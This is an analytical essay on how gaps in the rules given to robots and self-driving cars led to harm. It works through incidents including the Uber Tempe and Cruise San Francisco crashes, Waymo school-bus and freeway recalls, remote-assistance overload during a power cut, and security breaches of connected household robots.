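A robot that does not expect this help can stop. Suppose a robot needs a gap of 1.2 metres, including a margin on each side, and is travelling down a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people walk towards it side by side, taking up the left-hand 1.5 metres. The robot predicts that they might drift into the free space by 0.2 metres in the next second and by 1.5 metres in the next five. That leaves 2.3 metres certain to be free one second ahead, but only 1 metre five seconds ahead. If the planner treats every place that somebody might occupy as blocked, it finds no safe path and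 the robot stops, although more than half of the corridor is empty.

Better prediction would solve the problem in this corridor, but not in a dense crowd. Trautman and Krause named it the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), and argued that it persists even if the robot predicts each person's path perfectly. Among commuters who walk 80 centimetres apart, there is no gap of 1.2 metres, and none will appear as long as the robot assumes that everyone's path is fixed. A person gets through because the others turn a shoulder or shorten a step when they see her coming. The robot therefore has to predict how people will respond to its movement, and plan its path together with theirs.

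Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot navigation planners in a busy university cafeteria for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015). In 488 runs, a planner that did not model cooperation between people and the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. Assuming that people would not make way was cautious but did not make the robot safer, perhaps because a robot that stops and swerves is hard to walk around. At about one person per square metre, the best planner did roughly as well as a human operator steering the robot by remote control.

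The failure here does come from a gap. Nobody has specified how much a robot may rely on others to make room, so whoever writes the planner has to choose. If the planner assumes no cooperation, the robot gets stuck, and if it assumes a great deal, the robot effectively pushes in. A cafeteria full of students is a favourable place to rely on cooperation, but someone who cannot see the robot or step sideways will not make the adjustment the model predicts.

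### The same robot on different wards

How willing people are to accommodate a robot depends on where they encounter it. In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Mutlu and Forlizzi observed and interviewed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot to carry supplies between departments. Staff on the postnatal wards fitted the robot into their routine and were friendly towards it. On the medical wards, many staff resented the same robot, and some resisted using it.

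Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients and the work. Staff on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions, and the corridors were busy and cluttered, so the robot often got stuck. These staff also felt that they had to deal with the robot while others benefited from it. On the postnatal wards, the pace of work gave staff more time to attend to the robot whenever it arrived.

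A robot that announces its delivery at the nurses' station follows the same instruction on both kinds of ward. Whether the announcement is helpful or rude depends on a norm about when one may interrupt a nurse, which the instruction leaves out. A new colleague would learn that norm within days from the looks she got. The robot could not detect such reactions, so the staff had to adapt to it.

The study covers a single hospital, and the wards differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to norms about interruption and how much to equipment in the corridor. A robot stuck behind a trolley has a navigation problem that better social behaviour would not fix. Mutlu and Forlizzi's method still suited their question, because the robot's own records would have shown completed deliveries on both kinds of ward but not the resentment.

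### Delivery robots and access to the pavement

The delivery robots that some US states treat as pedestrians rely on strangers to make room. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti filmed robots for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). They describe how passers-by do much of the work of keeping the robots moving by stepping aside or waiting, often with hardly a glance. This courtesy is easy to overlook, so an operator might count such an encounter as a success for its software.

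Some pedestrians cannot step aside for a robot. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. The lights were about to change. Her article for CityLab, *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), describes how she forced her way up on to the pavement. The university temporarily suspended the robots.

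The robot seems to have been waiting to cross where a pedestrian would wait. A written rule to stop at the kerb until the way is clear would have put it there. Such a rule lacks an exception that most people would make without thinking, which is to leave the slope free for someone who can't use the step. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops in the middle of a slope 1.2 metres wide, it leaves 30 centimetres on either side, which is enough for a person on foot to squeeze through but not for a wheelchair.

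Once somebody has pointed out that a robot should not wait on kerb slopes, a developer can add that exception, for example by marking the slopes on the robot's map as no-waiting areas. Other exceptions will still be missing. For instance, a robot that pulls over to the building line to let people pass may stop on the route that a blind person follows with a cane.

More recent evidence is mostly reports of individual encounters. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood, California, spread widely online. It appeared to show a delivery robot crossing in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping, after which the two collided. The video doesn't show whether the robot failed to detect the scooter, predicted its path badly or followed a rule to stop when someone was close. Each cause would need a different fix, and only the operator has the sensor records that could identify it. Later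 that year, a petition in Chicago asked the city to pause its delivery-robot trial and release data on safety and accessibility. Such campaigns gather accounts of which problems occur but can't establish how often, because people who had no trouble seldom write in and the operators have the figures for trips and distances.

Pavements also have no equivalent of the cameras on Austin's school buses, and no law makes it an offence to wait on a kerb slope for ten seconds too long. If a wheelchair user sees a robot in the way and turns back to find another crossing, nobody files a crash report. The operator's log may show only that the robot waited for the lights and completed its delivery.

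## Accident investigations in which the robot's rules had a gap

When a robot injures somebody, outsiders can sometimes see records that its operator would otherwise keep private. Investigators obtained detailed logs after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and after a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. These logs help distinguish a gap in the software's instructions from a failure to detect something. In a third case, a driverless taxi hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The published speeds come from the company, and the dispute is about how fast a careful driver would have been going.

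### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In Arizona, a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk must yield to vehicles, while a driver must "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". Human drivers understand that they must take this care even when a pedestrian has failed to yield.

Uber's software classified each object it detected and predicted its path from its earlier positions and a likely goal, such as travelling along a lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere by extending her observed movement, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and predicted that they would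 stay where they were.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a multilane road as one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat, approached. The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
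|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
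| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer round Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no warning during that second. Afterwards, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car, travelling at 39 mph, hit and killed Herzberg.

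The law made it clear to a competent driver that they should brake for a woman in the road. The gap was in Uber's representation of the law, which left out the possibility that people might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed in such places. It trained operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators said they encountered such pedestrians routinely.

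Perception also failed, since the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classified her as one, it might have predicted her path from her movement, even without a goal for her. If it had kept her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, they would have shown somebody moving steadily across the lanes. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian partly to the lack of a crosswalk. If that is right, the gap in the rules may have affected perception too.

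The braking rule also had a gap, because it did not provide for reducing the force of a collision that the car could not avoid. Uber also limited the increase in deceleration to 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that limit, a car that began braking at once would have lost only about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have doubled the loss to about 16 mph if the maximum braking force stayed the same.

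The design relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the collision. It names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

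Uber had weakened the protection that a human operator was supposed to provide. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

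The gaps in the software's rules help explain why it did not brake, and the operator's distraction explains why she didn't either. Naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause is reasonable, because braking was her job and she had time to do it. But people are known to be bad at supervising automation that seldom fails, so Uber should have expected some operators to stop paying attention.

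After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that a pedestrian might be crossing outside a crosswalk, to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. It also removed the one-second delay, worked with Volvo so that the factory braking system could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. When Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself and tested many changes together, so the result cannot show whether filling the crosswalk gap alone would have been enough.

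### San Francisco: stopping and pulling over

A driver who has hit a pedestrian should stop and find out where the person is before moving again. Drivers also learn to move their car out of traffic after a minor collision. These rules conflict if someone applies both literally, but a person knows to make sure nobody is under the car before clearing the lane.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, that explains how its driverless taxis chose between an emergency stop and pulling over after a collision. The software estimated the collision's severity from several facts, including what the car had hit and on which side. It made an emergency stop after a more severe collision. After a less severe one, it could make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk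 condition away from traffic. The software apparently used the side of the impact to estimate where the person was, since somebody struck by the side of a car is less likely to be underneath it.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk against a red pedestrian signal. A Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were accelerating towards the crosswalk in adjacent lanes. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her.

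The Cruise car started braking about a quarter of a second before impact and hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its front left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and travelled about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. By then, one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software classified this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact.

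The car moved because the software had recorded a side impact. Just before the collision, its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. This error, which Exponent calls the root cause of the movement after the collision, led the software to choose the outermost lane stop over the emergency stop.

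The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response would not have required it to move if its map had shown the edge of that lane in the right place. The conflict between stopping and clearing the lane depended on two factual errors, one about the woman's position and one about the car's.

Perception and mapping were therefore the main causes of the dragging, since the software did have a suitable response for a pedestrian hit by the front of the car. But the rules also had a gap, because nothing required the car to stay still when it had just hit something and could no longer account for a pedestrian it had recently been tracking. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive driver would have investigated the impact before driving on. A driver could have done so without knowing which part of the car had struck the woman.

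The term "minimal risk condition" may have made the second movement sound safer than it was. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that reaching such a condition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. Moving to the side of the road reduces the chance that another car will hit the stationary taxi, but for a person trapped underneath, any movement is likely to be worse than waiting.

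Remote supervision could have helped only if the car had waited for it. According to Koopman, remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again in less than two. Notes from Cruise's internal interviews record that one worker saw the pedestrian thrown on to the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board. Waiting for confirmation would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless bump, but this seems acceptable when a pedestrian may be involved.

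The experts disagree more about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman by commanding the brakes at the moment she landed in its lane, but concluded that a reasonable human could not have reacted in time, because people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman considers this analysis too narrow because the danger was visible earlier. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software checked only whether either might get in the Cruise car's way.

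This was a clearer gap in the specification than the failure to locate her after the impact. A careful driver who notices that the car alongside is about to hit somebody will slow down, because the person may end up anywhere. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have reacted to that first collision, but thinks others would have missed it or failed to predict where she would go.

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to use all due care and to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman believes the car may have broken this rule. Cruise has some room to argue that it did not, because the rule allows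 actions other than slowing down, but it is hard to describe accelerating towards a pedestrian as an action to protect her.

Cruise's conduct afterwards made it harder for regulators to learn how she was injured. By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not point it out. Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing it clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to them. Smith (2024), who writes about the law of automated driving, notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with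 GM.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. The change corrects how the car responds when a pedestrian's position is uncertain, and it works even if the sensors make the same mistake again. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

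### Santa Monica: a careful speed beside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

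Parents understand the relevant rule as "drive slowly enough by the school that you can stop if a child runs out". California's basic speed law requires something similar through its "reasonable or prudent" standard, but it doesn't set a speed for a street with children on the pavement and parked cars blocking the view, so a developer has to choose one. The public account doesn't include how Waymo's software arrived at 17 mph, or whether it accounted for the school, the time of day and the double-parked SUV.

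Waymo's comparison is little help in judging that choice if the modelled driver also approached at 17 mph, as "the same situation" suggests. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. The modelled driver brakes for only 1.2 metres before hitting the child at 14 mph, so she must have started braking two metres, or about a quarter of a second, later than the Waymo. The Waymo therefore beat a fairly demanding standard for human reactions.

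If the same human driver had approached at 10 mph and the child had appeared at the same distance, the driver would have stopped about 70 centimetres short of the child, even with her slower reaction. The Waymo would have stopped about 35 centimetres short if it had been travelling at 15 mph. These rough figures assume that the Waymo began to brake as soon as the child appeared. If it braked later, the child must have appeared further away, and a driver approaching more slowly would have had more room to stop. A modest reduction in approach speed could therefore have helped the child more than a superhuman reaction time.

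The comparison is still useful for judging how well the car responded once the child appeared, and for that purpose it makes sense to give both drivers the same starting speed. It also counters the claim that a human at 17 mph would easily have stopped. But it cannot show that a careful human would have done worse, because a careful human might have chosen a different speed. Records of how fast people drive on that street at drop-off would help, though they would show what is usual rather than what is careful, and many parents in a hurry probably drive faster than they should.

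Koopman makes much the same point in an independent criticism of Exponent's account of the Cruise crash, objecting that it switches between standards of comparison. The car compared well with a modelled human driver when the model covered only braking after the woman landed in the lane, but less well when the comparison began several seconds earlier, when a careful driver might have noticed the danger. Exponent itself assumes that drivers respond faster to hazards they expect, as they should expect children near a school at drop-off time. It allows a human two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one.

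NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation within a week. It asked whether the car had shown appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact. Britain's "careful and competent" test would raise the same difficulty, since a regulator would have to decide whether the test covers the car's choice of speed or only its braking.

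Of the three cases, this one depends most on a rule that the law itself leaves open. If Waymo's account is right, perception worked and the car braked promptly. Remote supervision could hardly have helped, because no remote worker could have responded in the fraction of a second available. That leaves the company's decision about approach speed. A developer could, for example, cap the car's speed near a school at drop-off time whenever parked vehicles hide the pavement. At 10 mph instead of 17, a car takes about nine seconds longer to cover 100 metres, and few passengers would object to that delay on a street full of children.

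### Why a crash report cannot give a rate

Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The gap in their rules mattered only when somebody crossed away from a crosswalk and the software misclassified them, so one death in 50,000 trips does not measure the risk the gap created. The cars would have had about 500 such encounters if they met such a pedestrian on one trip in 100, and about 25,000 if they met one on every second trip. The risk per encounter would be 50 times higher in the first case, and the crash report does not include the number of encounters.

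Earlier failures may also have left little trace. If an attentive operator braked for a pedestrian and prevented a collision, the records would have shown a routine takeover, if anything. In most of the 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian. The records therefore gave little warning of the danger, even though the software had the same gap on every trip.

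Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. This is closer to a rate, but only of injuries, and Cruise's cars could have made the same flawed choice between stopping and pulling over after collisions in which nobody was underneath. Investigators examine crashes because somebody was hurt or might have been, so their reports leave out the many occasions when a bad rule did no harm. Estimating how often the rule failed would require searching the whole fleet's logs for situations in which it applied, including those that ended well.

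A single case can still justify changing a rule. The rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg, so once investigators found that the software discarded a person's earlier positions, they knew the other cars would do the same. Uber could correct this without knowing how often it happened. Knowing the rate would have been more useful for deciding how urgently to look for other gaps, or whether the cars should have been on public roads at all.

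## How a network connection changes the risk

Uber's other test cars had the same faults as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg because they ran the same software. Most robots in public use also stay connected to the company that runs or made them. They use the connection to receive new software and maps and to send requests to remote workers, and an owner can use it to steer a vacuum cleaner from a phone. A connection can help fill gaps in a rule. It can also produce a correlated error, in which many robots make the same mistake at once because they share software, data or a service.

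### One reading for a whole fleet

Suppose 1,000 robots have to apply a vague rule, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most rules of this kind would therefore cause between 4 and 16 errors.

Suppose one software update gives all 1,000 robots the same interpretation of a rule, with a 1% chance that it is wrong. The average is still 10 errors per rule, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99, because the robots make either no errors or 1,000 on each rule.

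Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since two cars with the same software still see different streets. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' errors, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of robots and p is the chance of an error. With 1,000 robots and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, ten times what it would be if the robots' errors were independent.

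Correlation between errors matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A city can cope with ten stalled cars a day, but a thousand on one evening may block every route to a hospital. If each error instead led only to a £50 fine, two fleets with the same average error rate would pay the same in the long run, whether or not their errors were correlated. Correlation also makes a clean record less informative, because a thousand cars that handle one kind of junction correctly have tested the same interpretation of the rules many times.

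On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to infer. NHTSA concluded from the one incident in Atlanta that other Waymo cars had probably passed school buses too, an inference it could not have made about other motorists from one human driver.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a Waymo freeway recall that shows how widely a fault can spread and how quickly it can be corrected. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Seven human drivers might also have followed one another through a gap in the cones, but Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled cars had the defect.

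Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The rule was clear on this point, since any driver knows that a row of cones closes a lane. As with the school buses, the fault lay in how the company ranked its own rules or in the software's perception. If software misread a vague rule, the error would spread through a fleet in the same way.

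Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents. It began updating the software on 16 June and had reached every car by 29 June. Owners of ordinary cars usually have to take them to a garage for a recall, and many never do.

Withdrawing the cars was the quickest protection, though, and the repair proved insufficient. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its freeway ban on 11 November and made it public on the 17th. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that these incidents came after corrective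 action for the May incidents.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets, including those outside California. According to Potter, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Three of the cars were in the same closure, so those cases were not isolated from one another, though the episodes may have been rare as a share of all trips.

### A school bus in Austin and a worker in Michigan

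A network connection also lets a robot ask a remote worker how to interpret an unclear rule. Remote workers make mistakes too, and the way a company words a self-driving car's question can make a mistake more dangerous.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights on and two stop arms extended. The street had two lanes each way, a left-turn lane and no physical divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

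According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other cars passed the bus before the worker replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a fifth car followed.

The law was clear, and the car had already complied. The worker's answer was factually wrong, so this was a failure of human perception or attention. The public account doesn't establish what the worker could see. One speculative explanation is that the four drivers who had already passed the bus made the mistake more likely, because a stream of passing cars suggests that a bus's signals are off.

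The design of the exchange gave one short answer a great deal of influence. Suppose a car's own software estimates an 80% chance that a bus's signals are on, and remote workers who are asked whether they are on answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 encounters, the signals are on in 800, and the worker wrongly answers "no" in 16 of them. The signals are off in the other 200, and the worker correctly answers "no" in 196. So 16 of the 212 "no" answers, or about one in 13, would send a car past a bus that was still loading.

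If the car needed a "no" from two workers before moving, and their errors were independent, the figure would fall to about one in 600. It would fall much less if both workers saw the same blurred picture, because their errors would be correlated. A developer could also require the car to stay stopped while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever a worker answers. The car would lose some time behind buses with faulty signals, which seems a minor drawback.

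By September 2026 the NTSB had not published a probable cause for the 12 January case, though it intends to issue safety recommendations. It is also examining a 14 January case involving a bus on a special-needs route. It began looking into another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote workers.

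Remote help has worked better after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica later that January, it stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The Cruise car in San Francisco, by contrast, had started pulling over before any remote worker could intervene. Remote workers are most useful when the car can safely wait for them, as it can after stopping for a bus or a collision, but not when a child runs into the road.

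### San Francisco's power cut

A single car can safely wait for an answer on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars waiting together create a hazard. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city.

Californian drivers must stop at a dark signal and go when it is safe. Waymo's cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm its decision. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road. During the power cut, the requests came in a burst, the workers fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

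*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) says Waymo had only slightly more than 800 cars in the whole Bay Area. If that is right, some cars must have stopped more than once, and some later accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars.

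A simplified queue shows how quickly this can happen. It has 40 remote workers who can each answer two questions a minute, or 80 in total. On an ordinary evening the cars send 50 questions a minute and hardly wait. If dark signals raise this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait almost four minutes. Doubling the demand has increased the delay from seconds to minutes. The queue stops growing when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new questions.

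On ordinary days, cars meet puzzling situations at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. A company that staffs for independent requests will be short of people whenever one event confuses many cars. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company could increase the number of workers to meet demand. His colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

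A car can also lose its connection altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. Before Waymo published its account, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered three explanations: the cars had lost contact, they had rejected the advice they received, or the system for managing requests had failed under the load. Waymo's account supports the third and doesn't mention any loss of contact. Whether the connection fails or the request system does, somebody has to set a rule for how many seconds a car waits for an answer and whether it then goes on, parks or stays where it is.

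The county transport authority, SFCTA, reported that one stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 6 p.m.

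More than 60 cars were stuck until someone came to move them. The telephone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

The minimal risk condition does not deal with this well, because it concerns one vehicle at a time. A car that stops with its hazard lights on may have reduced its own risk of a crash, but if another stops in the next lane for the same reason, the two have closed the street. Smith observed that some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, so workers might have had to release them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately cannot work out that order.

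Smith has argued for years that the definition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably doesn't qualify as able to handle its own failures. A standard for fleets would also have to cover how many cars may be stationary on one street, and whether an ambulance can still get through. Parking at the kerb before the queue builds up would usually be better than stopping at the junction, but somebody has to recognise early that a local fault has become citywide.

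Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports somewhat different lessons from two vehicle safety specialists. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman thinks regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. Koopman's demand covers more of the problem, because more staff would shorten the wait for remote help but could not help cars that had lost their connection.

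Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so a car at a dark signal doesn't need to contact a worker, as Jain explained at the hearing. The notice indicates that the signal is probably off rather than hidden from the car's cameras, but it doesn't settle how assertively the car should take a turn in a jam. A mistaken notice would also reach every car, and a car whose view of a working red light is blocked might then treat the junction as a four-way stop.

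The update was specific to power cuts. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in the city in November 2026 and held up traffic, and that the company paused its service again.

### When a stranger gains access

Outsiders can also use a robot's connection to take control of it. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities. They used one to shout racial abuse at a family in Minnesota and another to chase a dog round a house in Los Angeles, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported.

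In early 2026, The Verge reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner had unintentionally gained access to about 7,000 others. He could see live pictures from inside people's homes and floor plans the robots had made. DJI then restricted the access. One fault in a shared service had exposed homes in many countries at once, which is a clear example of correlated error.

Legged robots have had similar faults. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed two in machines made by the Chinese company Unitree. One would have let an outsider watch through a robot dog's cameras and steer it. The other gave an intruder full control of several newer robot dogs and humanoids, and a compromised robot could then compromise others nearby. The researchers' demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often such attacks have happened.

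These are engineering failures rather than gaps in the robots' behavioural rules, since no reading of "clean the floor" includes chasing the dog. But a related gap in the rules can make them worse. A rule that a robot should obey its user does not define who the user is, and software usually accepts anyone with valid credentials. A person would notice a different voice giving orders, but a robot that checks only credentials would obey a burglar who had them as readily as its owner.

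The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets an open standard for preventing such access. It requires manufacturers of most connected products, including household robots but not cars, to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The main duties apply from December 2027. One manufacturer might process all camera images inside the vacuum cleaner and offer no remote viewing. Another might let owners watch their pets from work, and protect the images with encryption and a second password. Both could call their security appropriate, although only the first design makes it impossible for someone with a stolen password to see into the living room.

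As with machinery, the manufacturer decides first. The EU's machinery regulation is a little more specific about what cybersecurity must achieve. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand outsiders' "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" that would create a hazard. The manufacturer still has to decide which attempts are foreseeable, and each published break-in makes it harder to argue that a similar one was unforeseeable.

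The Cyber Resilience Act also contains some bright-line rules. Since September 2026, a manufacturer has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in its product, a deadline that officials can easily check. The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates, which a robot normally receives through the same connection that an intruder would want to use. Disconnecting the robot would keep many intruders out, but it would also stop the robot from receiving fixes for known faults.

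### Sending rules and closures as data

Road authorities already hold some of the information a robot needs about a road, and they can publish it in a form that software can read. In the United States, the Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for the location, lanes and times of roadworks. In Britain, section 93 of the Automated Vehicles Act allows ministers to require traffic authorities to supply digital information about their traffic orders, which include speed limits and banned turns.

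Such data could have helped in Phoenix, where the construction zones were planned in advance. An accurate record could have kept the cars off the ramps even if their software failed to recognise the signs. According to NHTSA, Waymo's remedy included a software update and operational changes to identify planned zones better. Data could also settle some legal questions, so that companies did not each have to decide them. For example, a Texan authority could record which roads have a barrier that exempts oncoming drivers from stopping for a school bus.

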